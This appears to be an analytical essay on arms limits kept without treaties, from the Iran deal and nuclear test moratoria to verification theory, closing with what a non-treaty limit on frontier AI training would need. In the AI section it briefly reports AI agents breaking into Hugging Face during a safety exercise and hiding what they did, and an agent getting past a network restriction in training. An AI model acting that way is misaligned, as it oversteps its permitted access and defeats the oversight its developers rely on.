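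In July 2025, a month after the first air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline for restoring the UN sanctions. According to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025), Iran would have had to resume talks with Washington, return to compliance with its inspection obligations and address its highly enriched uranium. The three governments said Iran did not seriously engage with the offer, and they eventually restored the sanctions.

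Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later it rejected a six-month extension. Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force on 27 September, according to a joint statement published by the German Foreign Office (2025). They include a ban on Iranian enrichment (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). Iran called the procedure invalid and said that all restrictions under the 2015 nuclear deal would end on 18 October.

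The deal's main limits would have expired even if everyone had stayed in it. The limit on centrifuges at Natanz would have ended in January 2026, and those on enrichment and the stock of enriched uranium in January 2031. The negotiators wanted time for trust to grow, but they did not settle what Iran could build after that.

### Whether a treaty would have held

The three bargains differed greatly in what a party would lose by leaving:

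| Bargain | Limit at home | Check | Benefit | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR entry, from 1993 | No missiles above the export threshold, with exceptions | No inspectors; national intelligence | Membership and access to space technology | Refused exports and possible American sanctions |
| South Korea, 1979–2021 | Missile range of 180 km, later 300 and 800 km | Secret terms; talks with Washington | American missile technology, later support for MTCR membership | Damage to relations with its main ally |
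| Iran, 2015 | 5,060 centrifuges enriching, 3.67% enrichment, 300 kg stock | IAEA inspectors | Relief from sanctions | For Iran, the return of UN sanctions; for the United States, no set penalty |

The Iran deal probably could not have been made as a treaty, because a treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Republicans who controlled the Senate in 2015 opposed the deal. Critics say that its informal status made withdrawal too easy. President Donald Trump could leave without a vote in Congress and without breaking a ratified treaty. A treaty would have had supporters in both parties from the start, and a later president might have found it politically harder to abandon.

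Governments also leave treaties. The Trump administration withdrew in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Moscow, which the Senate had approved, citing a Russian missile that violated it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Treaties usually require notice of withdrawal, which gives other governments time to respond, but a state can still leave. The INF Treaty lasted 32 years from signature, a decade less than the informal limits on South Korea.

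Legal force did not determine what Iran did either. The Security Council resolutions of 2006 to 2010 were legally binding and banned all enrichment, yet Iran installed thousands more centrifuges. It later removed most of them under a deal whose text called the step voluntary. The difference was that the deal offered sanctions relief and required only partial limits.

Canada proposed a treaty banning all ballistic missiles with ranges of 300 to 5,500 km, but by 1995 the MTCR's members had reportedly agreed not to pursue a global ban. Bowen doubts that the nuclear powers would have supported one, since most of China's missiles fell within that range. The MTCR's entry conditions got Brazil to give up its missile programmes without China's agreement, though they could not limit China's own missiles.

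The Iran deal's greater weakness was that its penalties were one-sided. Iran's breaches could bring back UN sanctions within about 65 days, but an American withdrawal triggered no penalty. The other parties could not replace the economic benefits Iran lost when the US withdrew, because foreign banks and oil buyers feared American sanctions more than they valued trade with Iran. A treaty with the same terms would have had the same weakness.

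South Korea's limits lasted longer than the Iran deal's partly because both sides still wanted the alliance. Seoul had more to lose by breaking its promise than by asking for a change, and Washington could agree to a looser limit without ending the arrangement. The Iran deal had a commission to settle disputes, but Trump wanted longer and wider limits than Washington had accepted, and Iran would not reopen the deal.

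## Rivals who stopped without a treaty

The limits on Brazil, South Korea and Iran depended on what a stronger power could refuse or offer them. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such leverage over each other's nuclear programmes, because each designed and built its own weapons. Yet several times since 1958, they and other nuclear powers have stopped some activity at home when no treaty in force required it. Each could offer only its own restraint, and its main threat was to start again.

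### The moratorium of 1958

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and public fear of the fallout grew. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how this fear led to a pause in testing. In early 1958 the Soviet Union called for a joint halt, and at the end of March it announced that it would stop on its own. President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating.

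Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to answer this. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three held last-minute tests in September and October, the Soviet Union despite its March announcement. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

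The nuclear test moratorium consisted of parallel announcements, with no agreed text. When the one-year American pledge expired, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such pledge, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

Nobody built the control posts, so each government relied on its own instruments. In March 1961 Fisk sent McCloy, President John F. Kennedy's disarmament adviser, a scientific panel's estimate of what the American instruments could detect (*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). They had a 60 to 90% chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet explosion of 5 kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere. They could usually detect underground explosions above 5 to 10 kilotons but could not tell them from earthquakes, and they could detect almost nothing at very high altitude.

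The proposed international network would have helped less than its size suggests. The panel expected that after six years of construction, the network would still fail to identify 30 to 60 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that were at least as strong as a 20-kiloton underground test. To find out whether one of these was a test, inspectors would have to visit the site, and even then they might not find proof.

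The negotiators therefore spent most of their time on inspections. Moscow at first demanded what was effectively a veto over them. Washington wanted them partly to open up Soviet society, which gave Moscow a reason to distrust them. The two sides came close to a partial ban in the spring of 1960, but lost the chance after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

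### The preparations nobody stopped

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, according to Kennedy's address the following March (The White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). One had the force of 58 million tons of TNT. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

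Within a week, American intelligence agencies had explained the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. In CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), they judged that Soviet commanders had increasingly wanted tests, most urgently for missile defence, and that Western firmness over Berlin had prompted the final decision, probably in late July. In the spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected Washington to resume first and take the blame. The agencies did not list the French tests among the motives, although Moscow had complained about them.

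They also concluded that work at the test sites had been going on for many months. At a meeting of American officials that November, recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a Dr. Scoville said the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring, with a heavy build-up in the north from July. Soviet designers had been working since 1958.

Several things helped to hide this, or at least made it hard to act on. The instruments could detect explosions but not the months of preparation before them. Intelligence sources, including spies, had earlier given warning of Soviet test preparations, but Fisk's panel rated their ability to do so under a ban as "poor-to-good", a range too wide to offer much assurance. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended with the shoot-down. Washington learned of the announcement through intelligence channels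 before Moscow broadcast it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but officials had time only to draft a reply.

Nobody had promised not to prepare for tests, so the Soviet Union broke no promise until it announced them. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the November meeting that a treaty would not stop preparations either, and called this the most worrying fact. Early in 1962, according to Time, Kennedy said he would demand inspection of preparations as well as tests.

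In his March 1962 address, Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He rejected a pause with American laboratories on standby, arguing that top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place. The dates only partly support his argument. The United States was testing underground two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, so the lost readiness mainly affected atmospheric tests, which did not resume for almost eight months. Britain was in less of a hurry. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that London was very reluctant to resume and that neither the military nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests.

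The dispute over inspections continued after the moratorium ended. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then lowered its request to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would not accept more than 3. In August 1963 the three governments instead signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, and continued testing underground.

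### Test moratoria since the 1990s

The present moratoria on nuclear testing began as separate national decisions. Russia dates its moratorium to 1990, when the Soviet Union last tested. The United States has not tested since September 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month pause. President Bill Clinton then extended it. Britain, which used the American site in Nevada, stopped too. France paused in 1992, resumed testing in 1995 and stopped for good in January 1996. China declared a moratorium in July 1996, after its last announced test. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then declared moratoria. Since then only North Korea has tested, six times between 2006 and 2017.

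These pledges rest on a treaty that has never entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to restore the balance with Washington, according to its foreign ministry. The treaty still has 179 parties. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty is generally expected not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending.

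The treaty also created a way to check whether countries were keeping their moratoria. Its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors for seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests. But it can miss a very small explosion, and no government can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, counts fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945.

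On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people feared a return to explosive tests, while others thought Trump meant missile tests. Later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle what he meant.

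Trump also accused Russia and China of testing nuclear weapons, which both deny. The moratoria include no agreed way to resolve such an accusation. Each government has declared its own moratorium, so no common text defines a test, and the smallest explosions are the hardest to detect.

By late September 2026 neither country had resumed full-scale tests. On the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, the state outlet Sputnik reported in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). She repeated President Vladimir Putin's position that Russia will keep its moratorium but will have to respond if the United States or another signatory conducts a real test.

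That threat is the main deterrent to leaving. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so China would probably learn more from renewed testing. A government that believed its rivals were already testing in secret would see much less to lose by leaving.

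### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

In August 1991 a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed, and the Soviet Union began to break up while thousands of its tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea) were spread across its republics. President George H. W. Bush announced large American cuts on 27 September without waiting for talks, and invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later. These announcements and the ones that followed are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

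| Leader and date | Main pledges on tactical weapons |
|---|---|
| Bush, 27 September 1991 | Destroy all ground-launched warheads, including artillery shells; take tactical weapons off surface ships and attack submarines |
| Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Destroy warheads for artillery and short-range missiles, and nuclear mines; take tactical weapons off ships and multipurpose submarines |
| Boris Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Repeat the pledge on ground forces for Russia; destroy a third of naval tactical weapons and half of those for air defence and for aircraft |

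Gorbachev also announced a one-year pause in nuclear tests. By May 1992 Moscow had brought the tactical warheads in the other republics back to Russia. That July Bush said the American withdrawals from overseas land bases and ships were complete. Each side took thousands of warheads out of service. Russian officials later said they had cut their tactical stock by three-quarters.

Nobody outside Russia can confirm that figure, because the initiatives included no inspections or exchange of data. In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said Russia had not fully kept its pledge on ground forces. Russia rejected the charge, saying the pledges were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The United States had no procedure for taking the complaint further. American agencies have since estimated that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads left, a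 range consistent with either account. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush pledged.

The lack of verification also let the initiatives move quickly. The two governments had needed nine years to negotiate START, their treaty on long-range weapons, with its hundreds of pages on counting and inspection. In 1991 both feared losing control of warheads more than being cheated, and most of the weapons the initiatives covered had lost their purpose once Soviet armies were leaving central Europe. A pledge to give up something useful would have needed stronger assurances.

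### Stopping production of bomb material

By 1996, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all declared that they had stopped making fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium) for weapons. Experts believe China, the fifth recognised nuclear power, stopped around 1990, but it has never declared a moratorium. India, Pakistan and North Korea still produce it, and Israel may too.

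The United Nations General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Negotiations in Geneva have never properly begun, mostly because Pakistan objects that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, which have declared that they stopped production, ended the Cold War with far more material than they needed, so they gave up little by stopping. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that a moratorium can hold back a state that still wants to build.

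A ban on enrichment and reprocessing would be relatively easy to check, so difficulty of checking does not explain why the rivals had no treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that enrichment and reprocessing plants are typically large, few, slow and hard to disguise. A ban on turning the nuclear material into weapons would be much harder to check, because that work is quick and small in scale, and a state could do it at many military bases.

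### When inspection gives too much away

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to arms limits that would save both of them money because inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn where a state's defences are weak. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked. States refuse to do so because of what the inspectors would learn. An agreement has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

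Their model gives an exact condition for deterring a cheat. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates and the cheat can lose, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the secret work. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, since the rival will learn of a finished weapon and has a chance τ of noticing unfinished work. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

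With invented values of S = 4, G = 15 and k = 0.5, if secret work has a 20% chance of success per period, the rival must notice unfinished work 53% of the time. If the chance of success is 10%, noticing it 17% of the time is enough. Slow-moving weapons programmes can therefore be limited with fairly poor monitoring.

Two sides can make a deal without inspectors when satellites and spies already reveal enough. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and could not be hidden. They failed to limit air forces because nobody could tell the civil aircraft industry from the military one. Britain also resisted inspections because it feared revealing how low its stocks were.

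An open agreement with inspectors needs a way to verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s Washington proposed searches of Soviet missile sites at any time and any place, then concluded that it could not accept the same searches at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a sensor at a Soviet factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without exposing the others. No such method existed for Iraq in the 1990s, where the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and the sites the inspectors most needed to see were the ones that protected Saddam Hussein.

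The 1958 nuclear test moratorium fits the theory well. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The 1963 treaty was a closed deal.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives fit Coe and Vaynman's theory less easily. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so they would expect no deal without inspectors unless the temptation to cheat was very low. It probably was, for the reasons already given. But temptation is hard to measure, and an analyst who estimates it after the event can make the theory fit almost any outcome. Coe and Vaynman reduce that risk by relying on what officials wrote at the time.

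The theory also cannot account for every failure. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor as one solution, and the test-ban network acts as one because its seismic stations reveal little beyond tremors. The Senate still rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and the objections included doubts about verification and about whether the American arsenal would stay reliable without tests.

### Technology with civilian uses

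*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses, which almost all technology has to some degree. States have agreed limits on reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships, so a civilian use does not by itself prevent a deal. Whether states reach a deal depends on how hard it is to tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology is built into armed forces and the economy.

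Inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation if the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. If the technology is widespread, close inspection exposes much else, including commercial secrets. Either problem can be managed on its own. For example, an enrichment plant for fuel looks much like one for weapons, but a country has only a few, and inspectors can measure what comes out. Agreement is hardest when a technology has both problems, because the inspections needed to catch cheating also reveal the most.

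Nuclear testing is among the easiest activities to limit. Only earthquakes and large mining blasts resemble a test, and a country can stop testing without changing anything in its economy. Limits on testing have therefore come closer to being universally observed than any other pledge described here.

Neither theory explains much about timing. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. The 1991 pledges came a few weeks after the Moscow coup.

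### Five conditions

These cases, and the bargains with weaker states before them, suggest five conditions for a limit that lasts without a treaty in force:

1. Each government states a limit on its own activity.
2. Others can check whether it keeps the limit.
3. It gains something by keeping it.
4. It loses something by leaving.
5. The limit covers everyone able to break it.

| Case | Conditions missing or weak | Result |
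|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | No limit on preparations; weak checks underground; low cost of leaving; France outside | Collapsed after 34 months |
| Test moratoria since the 1990s | No inspections on the ground; no common definition of a test; North Korea outside | No declared test by a major power since 1996, but Washington and Moscow both threaten to resume |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | No check; little cost of leaving | Thousands of warheads withdrawn; a dispute nobody can settle |
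| Fissile production moratoria | Little checking; little cost of leaving; China undeclared, others still producing | Kept by states that already had enough |
| Missile regime entry terms | No inspectors; applied only to applicants | Worked on states with the least need for missiles |
| South Korea's missile limits | Little public evidence of checks; North Korea outside | Lasted 42 years, then ended by consent |
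| Iran deal | No cost of leaving for the United States | Broke down after the American withdrawal |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Calls for restraint in developing missiles but sets no ceiling | Subscribers such as India kept building |

None of these arrangements met all five conditions, yet some lasted a long time, so the conditions cannot all be necessary. The conditions also come from the same few cases in the table, so the table is not a test of them.

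The most important condition for a limit to last seems to be that each side gains from keeping it. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no verification, but both sides still withdrew thousands of warheads they no longer wanted. The Iran deal had the best verification of any case here, but the United States left once a president decided that it gave the country too little. The more capable the countries outside a limit are, the more their absence matters. North Korea's six nuclear tests did not lead any other state to resume testing, but its missiles were the main reason Seoul and Washington kept loosening the limits on South Korean missiles.

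Checks matter most when a government still wants what it has given up, as the Soviet armed forces did in 1961.

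## What a non-treaty limit on frontier AI development would need

No agreement between governments limits how large an AI model anyone may train. The nearest thing is a promise that 16 companies made in 2024, and each company decides for itself when its promise applies. The United States and China both still want more capable AI, so a limit would be harder to keep than the nuclear warhead withdrawals of 1991, which mostly removed weapons neither side wanted. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 and later collapsed is a closer precedent.

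### What the companies have promised

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI were among the first companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory agreed to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. This promise applies to training, which the export guidelines do not cover. But each company sets its own threshold, no outside body is responsible for checking it, and a company that breaks the promise loses only some reputation.

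Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can change such a promise. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The nuclear suppliers solved a similar problem by all agreeing to insist on inspections, but Anthropic had no such agreement with its competitors. With the best models only about four months apart, few companies will have a lead large enough to make them pause.

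On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

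The signatories are to monitor what their models can do during training, but they may train models of any size. The outside auditor is the most useful part for a future limit, because someone other than the developer has to check compliance. But the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

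During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives a matching Chinese account. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

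VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel would need. Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. One likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own to complete a task) breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done.

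A channel of this kind deals with accidents after they happen, so it does not limit training. But a limit would require companies to report large training runs, and a government that makes them report incidents could use the same staff and legal powers for this.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his description of the agreement's scope varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he first said it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An agreement limited to major actions would leave out most of what an army does.

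Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement, though it reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for the understanding is therefore one American official's account. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published a narrower statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

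The reported guardrails are vaguer still. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" (Chang, Ordoñez and Myre, 2026, *The latest from Trump's press conference*). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be positive, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. They may have agreed that some rules would be good, but there is no public sign that they agreed on any.

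Measured against the five conditions for a lasting limit, the existing arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Limit on training | Outside check | Cost of leaving | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Only above a risk threshold each company sets | None required | Reputation | Companies that signed |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | No general pledge to pause | Set by the company | Reputation | Anthropic |
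| White House accord, 2026 | None | Outside auditor, no common method | Reputation | Six American companies |
| US–China dialogue and channel | None | None | None stated | Both governments |
| Shenzhen statements | None | None | None stated | Both governments, if China confirms them |

The missing condition, a gain from keeping the limit, is hard to assess when there is hardly any limit to keep.

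### Why the governments object to slowing down

Trump objects that rules would make the United States lose its lead. In September he said that he himself would be a sufficient guardrail and called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in the same speech he opposed any "globalist" regulation but also said that AI had some negative sides and called for caution. Bessent argued that the American lead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using, which would make slowing down dangerous.

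China's objection is harder to establish. Shortly before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi's own published remarks are about cooperation and human control. Beijing's formal position, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold others back. This is an objection to limits imposed from outside and does not rule out a limit that binds both sides equally, though China might still find an equal limit unattractive.

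Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has reason to refuse a freeze, because it would lock in the other side's advantage, as Pakistan says a ban on producing bomb material would lock in India's. A freeze would also end a race that the country still hopes to win.

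### The case for pacing, and the companies that paused

The main case for slowing down has come from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees argued for pacing in a letter, and in September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun speeding up its own development across the industry. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

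Embedded evaluators would provide an outside check, and the other two steps would extend a limit to more of the developers who could break it. This order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, whereas a company that slows down first falls behind. But until the second and third steps happen, the evaluators have no common limit to check.

Two companies stopped some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past a network restriction during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they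 could operate tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses were real restraint by companies under heavy competitive pressure, but they were meant to repair safeguards. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and no rival promised to wait. The pauses resemble the Soviet Union's announcement in March 1958 that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing, except that the companies weren't trying to get their rivals to join. They show that a developer can quickly halt a kind of training even when it has a large financial interest in continuing.

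### Limiting training compute

Training compute is the easiest quantity to limit, because large amounts of it need many chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose two governments agreed to cap the training of any model at 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the speculative estimate for Grok 4. Suppose also that a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume the developer gets 35% of their full speed.

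time = 10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) = 2.86 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 330 days

Each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster draws roughly 150 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, as well as cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Its owner has to order chips far in advance from a few companies. Another government could probably find such a site without inspectors, much as the great powers could see each other's battleships being built between the wars.

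Outside observers cannot see how a data center's chips are being used. The same building could serve millions of customers, run thousands of small experiments or train one very large model. Satellite images and electricity records therefore show how much a country could train, but checking what it actually trains requires some access to the site.

A cap on training runs also leaves a state free to collect chips. With a million chips, the run above would take 33 days. A government that broke the cap could finish before its rivals had agreed on a response, just as the Soviet Union could resume nuclear tests within days of announcing that it would. A useful agreement would also have to limit the number of chips in one place, or make them slow to switch from serving customers to training.

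Rising algorithmic efficiency weakens the cap further. The next table shows what happens after two years to a developer who wants a model as capable as 10²⁷ FLOP would produce today, and who still has 330 days to train it:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,000 | 17 MW |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,800 | 4 MW |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 250 | 0.4 MW |

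After a sixfold efficiency gain, work that would have needed a site obvious from space fits in a large room in an ordinary building. To hold capability steady, the two governments would have to cut the cap each year by the same factor that efficiency had improved. They would probably disagree about that factor, since careful estimates range from 3 to 60. A cap might itself slow these gains, but nobody knows by how much.

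Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre in 2023. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published the same year, lets distant groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would draw about 15 megawatts apiece, making each much less conspicuous than a single site with all 100,000. A split run loses some efficiency and more people know about it, but inspectors cannot simply look for the biggest buildings.

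The total number of chips is harder to hide. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need about nine years to do 10²⁷ FLOP. But if efficiency rose sixfold a year, a developer that waited two years could reach the same capability on that cluster in about three months. Counting chips therefore makes a limit fairly easy to check for several years, which are probably the best time to negotiate something more demanding.

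### Limiting kinds of training, or automated research

Governments could instead ban particular kinds of training, such as training a model to break into computers or to act for long periods without supervision. This would target the danger more directly than a limit on size and leave most commercial work alone. OpenAI and Anthropic took this approach in their own 2026 pauses, stopping certain types of reinforcement learning while continuing other work.

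A company can do this because it knows what each of its runs is for. An inspector would have to look at the training data, the tasks and the way the developer rewards the model, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Training a model to find security flaws so that engineers can repair them also looks much like training it to exploit them. Vaynman and Volpe consider a technology hardest to limit when its harmful uses are difficult to distinguish from its harmless ones and it is used throughout the economy, as AI is.

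A limit on automated AI research would restrict how much AI research companies may hand over to AI systems. Without one, automated researchers could raise the yearly gain in training efficiency. If that gain rose from sixfold to sixtyfold, a cap on training compute would need to fall sixtyfold each year to hold capability steady, and no government could verify compliance with it for long.

It is also the hardest of the three limits to define. Engineers already use AI to write code, so a rule would need to specify how much human direction is enough. The work runs on the same chips that serve customers, so chip counts and power use would not reveal it. Evaluators inside the company could interview staff and follow how decisions are made, and employees could report violations. These checks might work for a few large companies that accept evaluators, but would be weak against a state laboratory.

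| What the limit restricts | What outsiders can see | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large sites, power use, chip purchases | Better methods; several small sites |
| Kinds of training run | Almost nothing without access to data and code | Describing forbidden training as permitted |
| Automated AI research | Almost nothing without people inside | Claiming that humans direct the work |

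Two governments that distrust each other could begin to check a compute cap now, but not limits on kinds of training or on automated research. The cap loses its effect soonest of the three, however, so they might start with it and add the other two as evaluators gain experience.

### What inspectors could check

In 2025, three groups of researchers studied how governments might verify limits on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, examines how states could tell whether others were complying under several possible agreements. It argues that their ability to do this can determine whether an agreement is politically possible, and that much of what verification would need still has to be built.

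*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed account of the tools. It describes six largely independent ways to check a rule on large-scale training or use. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues say only that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way. Many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested, and they could be abused to spy on companies or concentrate power.

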